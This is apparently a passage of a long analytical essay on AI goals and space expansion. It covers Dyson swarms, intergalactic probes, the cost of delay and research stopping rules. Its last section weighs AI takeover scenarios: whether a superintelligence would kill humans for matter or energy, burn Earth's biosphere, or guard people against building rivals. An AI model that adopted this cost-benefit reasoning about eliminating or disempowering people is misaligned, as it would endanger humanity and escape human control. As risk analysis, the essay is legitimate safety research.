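They would get energy by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for a mirror.

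Armstrong and Sandberg assume the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and it takes five years to process it and put it in orbit. On these assumptions, each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in a year to make about 130 more. The new collectors power further mining, so growth is exponential. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

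Magnetic launchers would then fire the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for stopping. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80 percent of the speed of light takes a fusion rocket of about 14 tonnes, and stopping it from 99 percent takes one of more than a billion tonnes. Distance matters much less than speed, because a coasting probe needs no extra fuel for a longer trip. The probes would therefore head straight for every galaxy at once instead of hopping from star to star. On arrival they would build new swarms and send out probes to the stars around them.

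| Means of stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time for the swarm to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
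| No rocket; cosmic expansion slows the probe | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The title comes from the fusion case. Collecting the energy would take 754 to 11,400 years with 500-tonne replicators. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because coasting probes slow down as space expands, and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg used a figure from *A Map of the Universe* that counts only bright galaxies.

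The 31-year estimate for dismantling Mercury looks optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core might be difficult, but cooling the surface would be a problem too. Nine-tenths of the energy sent to Mercury goes into processing or waste. If all of that ended up as heat on the planet, then during the last four years of the work each square metre of Mercury would have to give off more than ten times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface. Most of the processing would have to happen elsewhere, or the work would have to go far more slowly.

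Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out on the longest trip for one to survive, and allow for 40. This number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to roughly 700 trillion. Slower probes are much less sensitive to dust. At 80 percent of the speed of light, fewer than two per galaxy are enough, and fewer than 1,024 would be enough with ten times the dust.

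All these figures assume that each probe exposes only one square centimetre to the dust ahead of it. This is conceivable for the 5-kilogram probe, which could be a metal rod a few metres long, but a 15-tonne probe as dense as iron would have to be a wire about 19 kilometres long. The heavy probes therefore seem to need a shield, which Armstrong and Sandberg discuss but leave out of their calculations.

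Even if the fusion launches needed a million times as much energy, the swarm could supply it in about 700 years. The paper makes a good case that an agent with a Dyson swarm would have enough energy to send probes to other galaxies, provided that small, reliable replicators are possible. It offers less evidence on whether the agent would want to, because it assumes a strong collective desire to colonise the universe.

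### The cost of waiting

Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. This follows from simple geometry. Light that leaves a year later gets one light-year less far, measured in today's distances, so the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion lost is about three times as large as the proportional change in radius:

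3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

This comes to about three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose roughly 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years 2 percent, and a billion years 20 percent. An agent that spent 100,000 years dismantling Mercury would lose about one in 50,000 of them. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies in the Milky Way's group would still be reachable.

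These figures depend on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. That assumption has become less certain. Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) describes how a survey of 15 million galaxies by DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, strengthened earlier hints that dark energy is changing. Centauri Dreams' *A Reversal of Cosmic Expansion?* quotes a study suggesting that the expansion may no longer be accelerating. If dark energy is fading, more galaxies may be within reach and an agent may lose less by waiting. Ord notes that if the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a probe could reach. If dark energy instead grew until it tore apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, an agent would have good reason to hurry.

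An agent with a linear goal would not postpone the launches for a year just to use the Sun's light at home, because the three galaxies it would lose contain far more than the solar system. But it would wait a year if that raised its chance of success by more than one part in five billion, the share it would lose by waiting. Ord makes this point about humanity and concludes that a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile if it noticeably improved the result. The same reasoning would make a patient AI careful, unless it feared that a rival would reach the galaxies first.

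### How patience and satiation change the answer

Suppose each star adds 1 to the value of an agent's goal, regardless of when the agent gets it. The Sun adds 1, and the rest of the reachable universe adds at least 10²¹. If it had to choose, the agent would use up the whole solar system to improve its chance of getting everything else by one part in a billion. Once its probes had reached other stars, nearly all its resources would be outside the solar system. To want nearly all of space in this way, an agent needs a goal whose value rises linearly with the number of stars, and it needs to be very patient.

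Impatience restricts an agent to its own neighbourhood more readily than it keeps it at home. Let ρ be the number of stars per cubic light-year, v the speed of the probes as a fraction of the speed of light, and δ the rate at which results lose value each year. If stars were spread evenly in all directions, all of them together would be worth as much to the agent as

8πρ(v/δ)³

stars that it could have immediately. There are roughly three stars per 1,000 cubic light-years near the Sun. With probes at half the speed of light, an agent for which results lose 1 percent of their value each year would value the surrounding stars as much as about 9,000 immediate ones. It would have no use for the Andromeda galaxy, which is millions of years away. At 10 percent a year the figure falls to about nine stars, and at 50 percent to less than a tenth of one. The reason even a fairly impatient agent might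 set out is that the number of stars within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives several reasons to expect advanced civilisations to be patient. A civilisation that has dealt with most threats to its survival has less reason to fear dying out before a distant reward arrives. Impatient civilisations may never finish projects that take millions of years, so those operating on the largest scales would be patient. A mind that runs as software could also pause itself until the result arrived, and so experience no wait. This last argument works only if the agent measures delay by its own experience, so it does not apply to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease by a fixed date.

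A satiable goal makes the rest of the universe less valuable but may not remove the incentive to go. Going from the power humanity controls today to the Sun's whole output takes about 45 doublings, and going from one star to all the stars in the reachable universe takes at least 70 more. If an agent's goal is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so the rest of the reachable universe is worth only about one and a half times as much to it as getting the Sun. It would not risk the Sun for a small chance of getting the rest. But once it had a Dyson swarm, it would have to risk far less, because the launches would use only hours of the swarm's output. Even that much energy would be too much only for an agent whose goal hardly benefits from more resources, such as keeping one museum in good order.

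Such an agent might still send out probes for protection. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation might expand to survive a nearby supernova or an internal war, to stop dissidents from escaping, or to prevent aliens from acquiring resources they could use against it. They suggest that it could station "police probes" throughout the universe, which would remain unobtrusive and inactive unless somebody tried to build something. The agent could then control billions of galaxies while consuming almost none of their resources. Some of these motives would apply less to a single AI, which might have no dissidents, but it would still have to worry about supernovas and aliens.

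### Space itself and what it contains

Most of these agents are indifferent to space itself. They want its matter and energy, and would stay at home if they could get as much there. An agent interested in space for its own sake might want to know what is in other galaxies or to put a telescope around every star. Some people have such goals. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the British Interplanetary Society, whose members explicitly want to start a colonisation project.

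How far an AI would expand into space depends on what it wants there. An AI astronomer that wanted all its findings in one place could use only galaxies from which a signal could still get back. Ord puts that limit at half the radius of the reachable universe, which leaves around 2 billion galaxies. An AI that wanted every galaxy to remain exactly as nature made it might spread further, because it would need guards wherever somebody else might start mining, and its guards wouldn't need to report back.

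The AI conservationist could leave nearly all of space alone even if it were obsessed with it, while the paperclip maximiser, which is indifferent to space, would turn as much of it as possible into paperclips. Predicting that superintelligent AIs will head for space is therefore not enough to predict what they would do there. Schmidhuber expects them to go for the resources beyond Earth, so his argument is about instrumental goals and does not require that AIs find space interesting.

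### Dense computing and distant copies

An agent that could get all the resources it wanted in a small volume would have much less reason to go anywhere. The futurist John Smart (2012), in *The transcension hypothesis*, claims that this always happens, because a universal process of development leads all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he describes this as a move into ever smaller and denser places with ever greater capacity for simulation, thought and feeling. At the physical limit, the result would resemble a black hole, through which civilisations might be able to meet. In a passage from his paper quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart calls civilisations that remain in ordinary space "developmental failures" and predicts that they will be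 very rare.

Dense computers have an advantage because signals take less time to cross them. This gives an agent a reason to make each computer small, but not to build only one, so it could build an extremely dense computer at every star. Smart's comparison with biological development is also weaker than it looks. Embryos develop predictably because natural selection weeded out the ones that did not, and it is unclear what would have done the same for civilisations.

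Armstrong and Sandberg have a more general reply to theories like Smart's. The turn inward could explain an empty sky only if it affected every civilisation and every group within it, whatever their values and however far apart they were, because one exception could be enough to fill many galaxies. This seems right as a reply to the claim about all civilisations, but a particular AI could still turn inward, especially if it wanted a single very fast mind.

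Such a mind could not spread over many galaxies anyway, because messages between them would take millions or billions of years. After about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies would lose contact for good. Sandberg and colleagues accept that this matters for goals that require contact. For example, there is little point in expanding far beyond a supercluster, which is a group of galaxy clusters, if knowledge has value only when the whole civilisation shares it. Isolation would not matter if the goal is happiness or beauty that has value wherever it occurs. It would not matter to a paperclip maximiser either, because it values paperclips even if nobody at home ever hears about them.

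Distant copies of an agent might also develop different goals over billions of years. Ord thinks civilisations would take this risk into account and might try to prevent it. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that sending probes directly to their destinations makes this change in goals less likely, because at most two rounds of copying may separate the original culture from any colony. That limits copying errors, but each colony would still have plenty of time to change after arriving. An agent that could not solve this problem might prefer a smaller territory that it could supervise.

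### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations might have good reason to *aestivate*, or sleep through a hot period, for more than a trillion years. Erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is a constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Clever designs can avoid most erasures, but a computer still has to erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will have fallen by a factor of roughly 10³⁰ and will stop falling. By this argument, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

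Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a computer does not have to dump its waste heat into the radiation of deep space. The present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and put the waste heat into the cold one. The number of bits it can erase before the two objects reach the same temperature depends on how far out of balance they were at the start, not on the temperature of deep space.

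Waiting therefore gains the civilisation nothing until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all these differences. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of space even gives it another reason to take control of more matter, including matter that would otherwise be useless. They caution that their model is crude, and that if the radiation within reach can absorb only a limited amount of heat, neither the original argument nor their reply may apply. Apart from these limits, their objection looks convincing, because the original argument treated one way of getting rid of heat as the only way.

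The disagreement is about when a civilisation would use its resources, since Sandberg and colleagues also expect it to expand first and then go dormant. Aestivation would give an agent a reason to stay near home only if its goal required distant parts of its civilisation to stay in contact. Ord calculates that, if computing takes so much less energy in the cold, a single galaxy in 500 billion years could do about as much as a billion galaxies that had to send back their results before losing contact.

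### The empty sky

Astronomers see no sign of expansion through space, which is odd if it takes few resources and serves so many goals. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light that set out five billion years ago could have come from 388 million. Either very few civilisations have arisen in those galaxies or something has stopped them from coming. Perhaps advanced minds, artificial or otherwise, generally don't want to.

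The empty sky is only moderate evidence for that possibility. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that advanced civilisations are common, and an independent 50 percent chance that they generally expand. An empty sky rules out only the case in which both are true. Three equally likely cases remain, and in one of them civilisations would expand if they existed, so the chance that they generally expand falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the chance that they are common was initially 10 percent, the chance that they generally expand falls only to about 47 percent.

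There may have been few other civilisations to expand into space so far. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced life should appear very rarely at first and then far more often. On that view, humanity is among the first 1 percent of civilisations of its type that will ever exist.

Fast expansion would also be hard to see coming. When the first light from a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light reaches Earth, the civilisation is already halfway here. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it has 1 percent of the distance left to cover. Olson (2015) found in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* that when expansion is fast, the expected number of visible civilisations tends to be less than one, however far away astronomers look. His other model, in *Estimates for the number of visible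 galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), was consistent both with expanding civilisations that nobody can see yet and with there being none.

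## Technology: how much research a superintelligence would pay for

Dismantling Mercury and sending probes to other galaxies would take machines that nobody can build yet. A superintelligence that wanted the resources of space would therefore need to do research first and decide when it had done enough.

Using technology, developing it and valuing it for its own sake are different. A paperclip maximiser with finished designs for its factories uses technology everywhere but develops none. An agent that wants as many computers as possible to exist, whatever they compute, is obsessed with one kind of technology, but once it knew how to build the best computers, it would put its resources into building them and do hardly any research. An agent that values inventing might put its resources into research instead and never build more than one of anything.

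In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defines technology as all the useful information that people can pass on through culture, which includes languages, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping as well as machines such as tractors. For an AI, a better planning method could be worth more than a better engine.

### Why better technology helps with most goals

Bostrom lists "technological perfection" among his convergent instrumental goals, meaning the search for more efficient ways to turn given inputs into whatever the agent values. Better algorithms let a software agent think faster on the same hardware, and better engineering lets a builder make more from less material and energy. He thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world as it wished, probably including self-copying probes.

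He does not think a superintelligence would always pursue better technology, because developing it, learning to use it and fitting it into existing systems all take resources. What counts as an improvement also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanical looms produced cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reason to oppose them.

An agent might also leave a technology undeveloped because it has no use for it, is too impatient to wait for it, or fears that rebels could use it against the agent. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI with a fixed task and no further need to improve its methods might similarly dismantle its laboratories.

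### When to stop

Suppose an agent will eventually have R units of resources. It expects another year of research to make them more productive by a fraction g. The research uses up c units, and the delay puts a fraction d of R out of reach. When these fractions are small, the year is worthwhile if

g·R > c + d·R

The gain grows with R, so an agent that expects to own billions of galaxies would do research that would be a waste for an agent with a single data centre.

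For a patient agent about to expand into space, d is about one in five billion, which is Ord's estimate of the share of the reachable universe lost to each year of delay. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, a year of research that made all later resources 0.001 percent more productive would be worth 200,000 extra galaxies, while launching a year later would lose about three. The agent could spend 50,000 years on this one improvement before the delay cancelled the gain. The resources the research uses hardly matter, because even the Sun's whole output is a tiny part of what the agent expects to own.

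Faster probes matter even more, because the volume within reach depends on the cube of their speed. If waiting a year raises their speed by one part in 16.5 billion, the agent makes up for the volume it loses by waiting. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, fusion rockets reach more than six times as many galaxies as fission rockets. Ord estimates that a delay of ten billion years would lose about 80 percent of the reachable galaxies. An agent with only fission rockets could therefore wait roughly that long for fusion and still reach more galaxies, if it did not care how many stars burned out in the meantime. An agent whose probes already travel at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach only about 3 percent more volume, even at the speed of light.

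Impatience affects how much research a superintelligence would do far more than satiation does. If results lose 10 percent of their value with each year of delay, research has to raise productivity by about 11 percent a year to be worth waiting for. Satiation matters less because research and delay both change the amount of useful resources the agent ends up with. As long as more is still better, agents with linear and logarithmic goals would both choose whichever option leaves them with more, although they might disagree about a gamble.

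A superintelligence could do much of its research after launching its probes, because radio signals travel faster than probes and could carry later discoveries to them. It would have a reason to wait only for improvements to the probes and their launchers, or for discoveries that might change its mind about going.

### How the returns run out

Under the same rule, the agent eventually stops doing research. Suppose it starts at half of the greatest possible efficiency, and each century of research closes half of the remaining gap. The first century raises efficiency from 50 to 75 percent, and the tenth adds about 0.05 of a percentage point. The 25th would add less than the agent would lose by waiting, so the agent stops after 24 centuries. By then it has lost about one two-millionth of the reachable universe. If each halving of the gap took 100,000 years, the agent would stop after 1.4 million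 years, having lost about 0.03 percent.

This example assumes that efficiency has a limit. The limit is obvious for some goals. If a paperclip has to weigh a gram, no amount of research will get more than 1,000 of them out of a kilogram of matter. The limit for computing is harder to find.

One limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's principle. The argument for waiting for a colder universe relied on this limit, which applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output reveals its input and no information is lost. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The information missing from the output ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

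Ordinary chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that conventional designs could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of 2023. These designs cannot reach Landauer's minimum, partly because a transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times that much energy to hold a bit reliably, and partly because a chip also has to charge the wires between its transistors. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued, conventional chips would reach the estimated 200-fold limit in the mid-2040s.

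Other computer designs might avoid Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information. It can recover the energy it uses for each step, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use except for correcting errors. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) says reversible computing is the only way around Landauer's limit and has no known fundamental minimum energy use.

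Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Lloyd calculated this limit for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter when the system has more energy. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Entropy limits its memory to roughly 10³¹ bits.

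Lloyd does not expect anyone to build this machine. Its contents would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's entire output. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Even if every transistor switched once per cycle, the chip would fall short of Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter by a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

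*Technological maturity* is the state in which nearly all useful technology that physics allows has been developed. Bostrom conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He accepts that this could be false, for example if some possible technologies are too difficult to develop even with endless effort. An agent that follows the stopping rule might also choose to end its research early. For example, a paperclip maximiser could master metallurgy without ever developing medicine.

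### Curiosity as a final goal

An agent might also want to learn for the sake of learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a formal account of such an agent. It keeps a complete record of its actions and observations, and a program that compresses the record by finding patterns in it. Whenever it improves the program, it gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits it saves:

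reward = bits needed before − bits needed after

In Schmidhuber's theory, how interesting something is depends on how fast the agent is getting better at compressing its observations of it. Suppose the agent's observations of falling objects take up a million bits, and discovering a law of gravity cuts this to 100,000. Its reward is the 900,000 bits saved. Going over the same observations again gives no further reward unless the agent finds a better law, as Einstein did after Newton. A dark room is boring because the agent can already predict everything in it, and a screen of random noise is boring because it contains no pattern to learn. The agent also gives up on a subject if it could learn more elsewhere for the same effort. Its interest in any one subject, including people, therefore fades as it learns.

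The agent's demand for resources might not fade. Compressing its record can never save more bits than the record contains, so the agent needs a constant supply of new material to learn from, and computers to store and study it. It would study whatever it expected to learn fastest, which might be number theory or music rather than technology. Schmidhuber explains art and science by the same drive. The agent can also create the patterns it learns, so it might compose puzzles for itself instead of looking for material elsewhere.

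Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into AI systems because it helps them with other tasks, especially when computing power is limited and outside rewards are rare. Here he assumes that understanding the past better can only help, and he deliberately ignores the possibility that curiosity could be harmful. This is reasonable engineering advice, but a system with a built-in reward for learning might keep learning after the knowledge stopped being useful for anything else, whereas a system that learns only to serve other goals would stop.

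### What might keep research going

There are endless theorems to prove, but an agent whose final goal isn't mathematical has a reason to look for one only if it might change one of the agent's decisions. Most theorems would never affect how to make paperclips, for example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about an AI whose final goal is mathematical. It consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The computers are only a means to that goal, so even this AI would stop improving their design once improvements no longer helped, though it might run them forever.

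Rivals give a superintelligence a stronger reason to continue research. Suppose two equally strong agents expect to fight over everything within reach, and a new weapon would raise one agent's chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent. The weapon would raise that agent's expected resources by 2 percent, even if it had no other use. Neither agent can safely stop research while the other may be continuing. Physics also limits weapons, but an agent might never be sure how far its rival had got, and there may be no final answer to how best to fight an opponent that keeps adapting. Some military research would therefore probably continue. It is less clear that research would take most of an agent's resources, because when both sides have nearly the best possible weapons, the number of weapons may matter more than their design.

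The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how near the limits are. Conventional chips may have room to improve by a factor of about 200, while Lloyd's figures allow for vastly more. A superintelligence would know more physics, but it might not be certain either. As Schmidhuber points out, no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so an agent could always wonder whether it had missed a simpler theory.

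A patient agent would therefore pursue research even if it was unlikely to succeed. If a year of searching had a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the productivity of all later resources, the expected gain would be 5,000 times the loss from waiting a year. The agent might keep looking for a very long time after its last discovery. But it would not have to postpone everything else, because it could radio most discoveries to probes it had already launched. It could keep one galaxy in 20 billion as a permanent laboratory and use the rest for its final goals. It would have reason to add laboratories only if they made a discovery sufficiently more likely.

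### Whether heavy early research is an obsession

An agent might put nearly all its resources into research for a thousand years and then hardly any for billions of years. Using sunlight this way makes sense while the agent controls only the Sun, because almost everything it will ever own is still out of reach. Over its whole existence, research might take far less than a billionth of its resources.

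Such an agent is not obsessed with technology, even during the first thousand years, because it wants research only for what the results let it do. Schmidhuber's curious agent would be obsessed with learning if that were its only source of reward, though not with any particular subject.

Someone who watched only the first thousand years might not be able to tell an agent that needs inventions from one that loves inventing. Giving each of them a manual of every technology that physics allows would probably show which is which. The agent that needs inventions would read the manual, stop doing research and start building, while the agent that loves inventing would have good reason not to read it, because the manual would leave it nothing to invent.

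## What it would cost to leave Earth and humanity alone

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky says that effective accelerationists, who want companies to build more powerful AI as fast as they can, think superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone even if nobody had managed to make the AIs care about people. They argue that the solar system is so big, and that an AI would be so busy with research and billions of other galaxies, that it would have no reason to disturb one small planet.

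The argument starts from the true claim that nearly all matter and energy lies beyond Earth. It also depends on three assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence could get hold of this matter and energy, which is plausible in the long run but not at the start, when all its factories would be on Earth. The second is that an agent with so much elsewhere would have no use for the little that Earth adds. This is true of an agent that soon has enough, but a paperclip maximiser values the last kilogram of iron as much as the first. The third is that an agent with no use for Earth would leave it habitable, but a Dyson swarm could darken the planet even if the AI wanted nothing from it.

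### A gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky concedes that the sunlight Earth needs is a tiny share of the total. Earth is a disc with a radius r of 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's light that hits it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

This agrees with Yudkowsky's figure of 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. He applies that share to the fortune of the French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger for that reason alone. Even if he gave his money away at random, the stranger would be unlikely to receive any, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

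One objection is that Arnault would surely pay $77 to keep eight billion people alive. Yudkowsky would agree, but he would say that Arnault's concern for them explains the payment far better than his wealth does. He adds that an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone.

He slightly overstates the point. Eight hundred gigawatts is about 4 percent of the power humanity uses today, but only two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. An AI that cared a little about people, and whose other goals could be fully satisfied, might refuse to give up 4 percent of its power but readily give up two parts in a quadrillion.

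Leaving a gap is also harder than the $77 suggests, because Earth moves. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, compares two designs for a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. In one, the builders leave a permanent empty band along the plane of Earth's orbit so that no collector blocks Earth's light. The collectors can be simple mirrors, but the band takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. In the other, each collector moves aside before it would block Earth's light. This gap follows Earth and takes up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, but the collectors need sensors and thrusters, which take extra material and time to build. The permanent band gives up nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's fortune.

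Both of Drescher's figures treat the Sun as a single point, and correcting this makes them much higher. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, and the beam of light travelling from its face to Earth is still about 860,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance. A moving gap there would have to take up about 14 millionths of the sphere to give Earth full sunlight, and a permanent band would have to take up about 0.7 percent. In Arnault's terms, these are roughly $2.3 million and $1.3 billion. Drescher's smaller gap would leave Earth with about one thirty-thousandth of its usual light. The AI could recover most of the light it lost by placing collectors farther out to catch what misses Earth, so $77 is the least it would have to give up.

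The AI would also have to maintain any gap in the swarm, since collectors fail and drift. Drescher warns that an indifferent AI might start with a swarm that let sunlight reach Earth and then allow the gap to close. Earth's surface would then freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries.

### The price of a delay

A patient AI that expects to own at least 10²¹ stars could give humans the whole Sun forever and barely reduce its total, but it couldn't recover galaxies that move out of reach while it waits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would mainly set the AI back by delaying its industrial growth. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

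In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes how an AI might spare people while it expands. It builds as fast as it can until it has enough industry to make shelters. It then slows down as much as necessary to avoid killing people while it moves them in, then resumes its expansion. This would keep people alive but might destroy almost all other life on Earth. To preserve the environment as well, the AI would have to do more of its early building in space, which Greenblatt thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one.

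The AI might also keep people only as uploads, working digital copies of their minds. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than one billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and keeping only uploads might take about one trillionth. The table converts between these shares and delays, using Ord's estimate that each year of waiting loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe.

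| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under 1 in 1.8 billion, probably under 1 in 5.5 billion |
| People, in shelters | Probably under 1 month | Probably under 1 in 66 billion |
| Uploads only | About 2 days | About 1 in a trillion |

Uploading people may not be much easier for the AI than sheltering them. Greenblatt remarks in the comments that the AI would have to round people up to scan them too, so the two delays might be similar. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, describes an even easier option, in which the AI lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

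People would need shelters mainly because of what industry does to the planet. According to Drescher, Earth absorbs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and waste heat equal to 1 percent of this would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. That 1 percent is nearly 100 times the power humanity uses now. Since the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, waste heat equal to all the absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by more than 50 degrees, even without changes in clouds or water vapour. If industry doubled its energy use every month, its waste heat would rise from 1 percent of absorbed sunlight to 100 percent in less than seven months.

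A Dyson swarm would threaten people by blocking Earth's sunlight, but only late in its construction. Drescher applies Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury and finds that Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years. Most of the loss would come in the last two or three. An AI that kept its early factories on Earth could therefore overheat the planet long before the swarm dimmed its sunlight.

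In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares stresses that an AI could also burn Earth's living matter for energy. It could use this energy to design technology or launch probes a little sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. If that matter holds about ten days' worth of sunlight, burning it might save the AI about ten days. That would gain it one part in 200 billion of the reachable universe, or at least five billion stars, so an AI with linear goals and no concern for life on Earth would have ample reason to do it.

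The rest of the planet's matter is a tiny share of what the AI could eventually own, but it is already within reach of the AI's first machines. If the AI could start with the Moon, the asteroids or Mercury, leaving Earth intact would delay it only by the time needed to move its work there.

### Killing people or guarding against them

People might also interfere with the AI's plans. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another. The first might easily defeat people armed with ordinary weapons but have more trouble with a rival superintelligence. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart for materials than to build a surveillance system that could stop them from building a rival, especially since they would try to get around it.

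A commenter disputes this in a reply, arguing that running several superintelligent guards for each person would not take much energy compared with what people need to live. If the guards used a kilowatt per person, ten times as much as a human body, the total would be 8 trillion watts. That is nearly half of the power humanity uses today, so it would be a heavy burden for an AI limited to Earth's present power supply. But it is only two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

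The risk of the guards failing could matter far more to the AI than the energy they use. For a patient AI, if guarding people instead of killing them raised the chance of losing everything by one in a million, that would be as bad as a delay of 5,500 years, and even one in a billion would be as bad as a delay of five and a half years. Another of Soares's critics estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems plausible once machines control every factory and weapon, but nobody has shown how to do it, and the guards would have to succeed for as long as people survived.

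However, the AI would need defences against other superintelligences even if it killed everyone. One commenter notes that a superintelligence can build new superintelligences far better than humans can, so it has to worry about its own successors. Those defences should also work against anything people could build with the few computers the AI left them. The AI could even take away all human technology and leave people alive, since eight billion people without factories would not build a superintelligence soon. But most people depend on factories for food, so many would die unless the AI fed them.

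The calculation is different for an AI that has not yet secured its power. Killing people might remove its most dangerous opponents, whom a weak AI would have fewer other ways to control. But it might also provoke the survivors to switch off data centres or destroy chip factories while they still could. Greenblatt argues that an AI that is steadily gaining influence has little reason to take this risk, and that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Commenters reply that people who seize a government usually want somebody to govern, trade with and tax, whereas an AI with enough robots might not, so the comparison with coups seems more useful while AIs still need human workers than afterwards.

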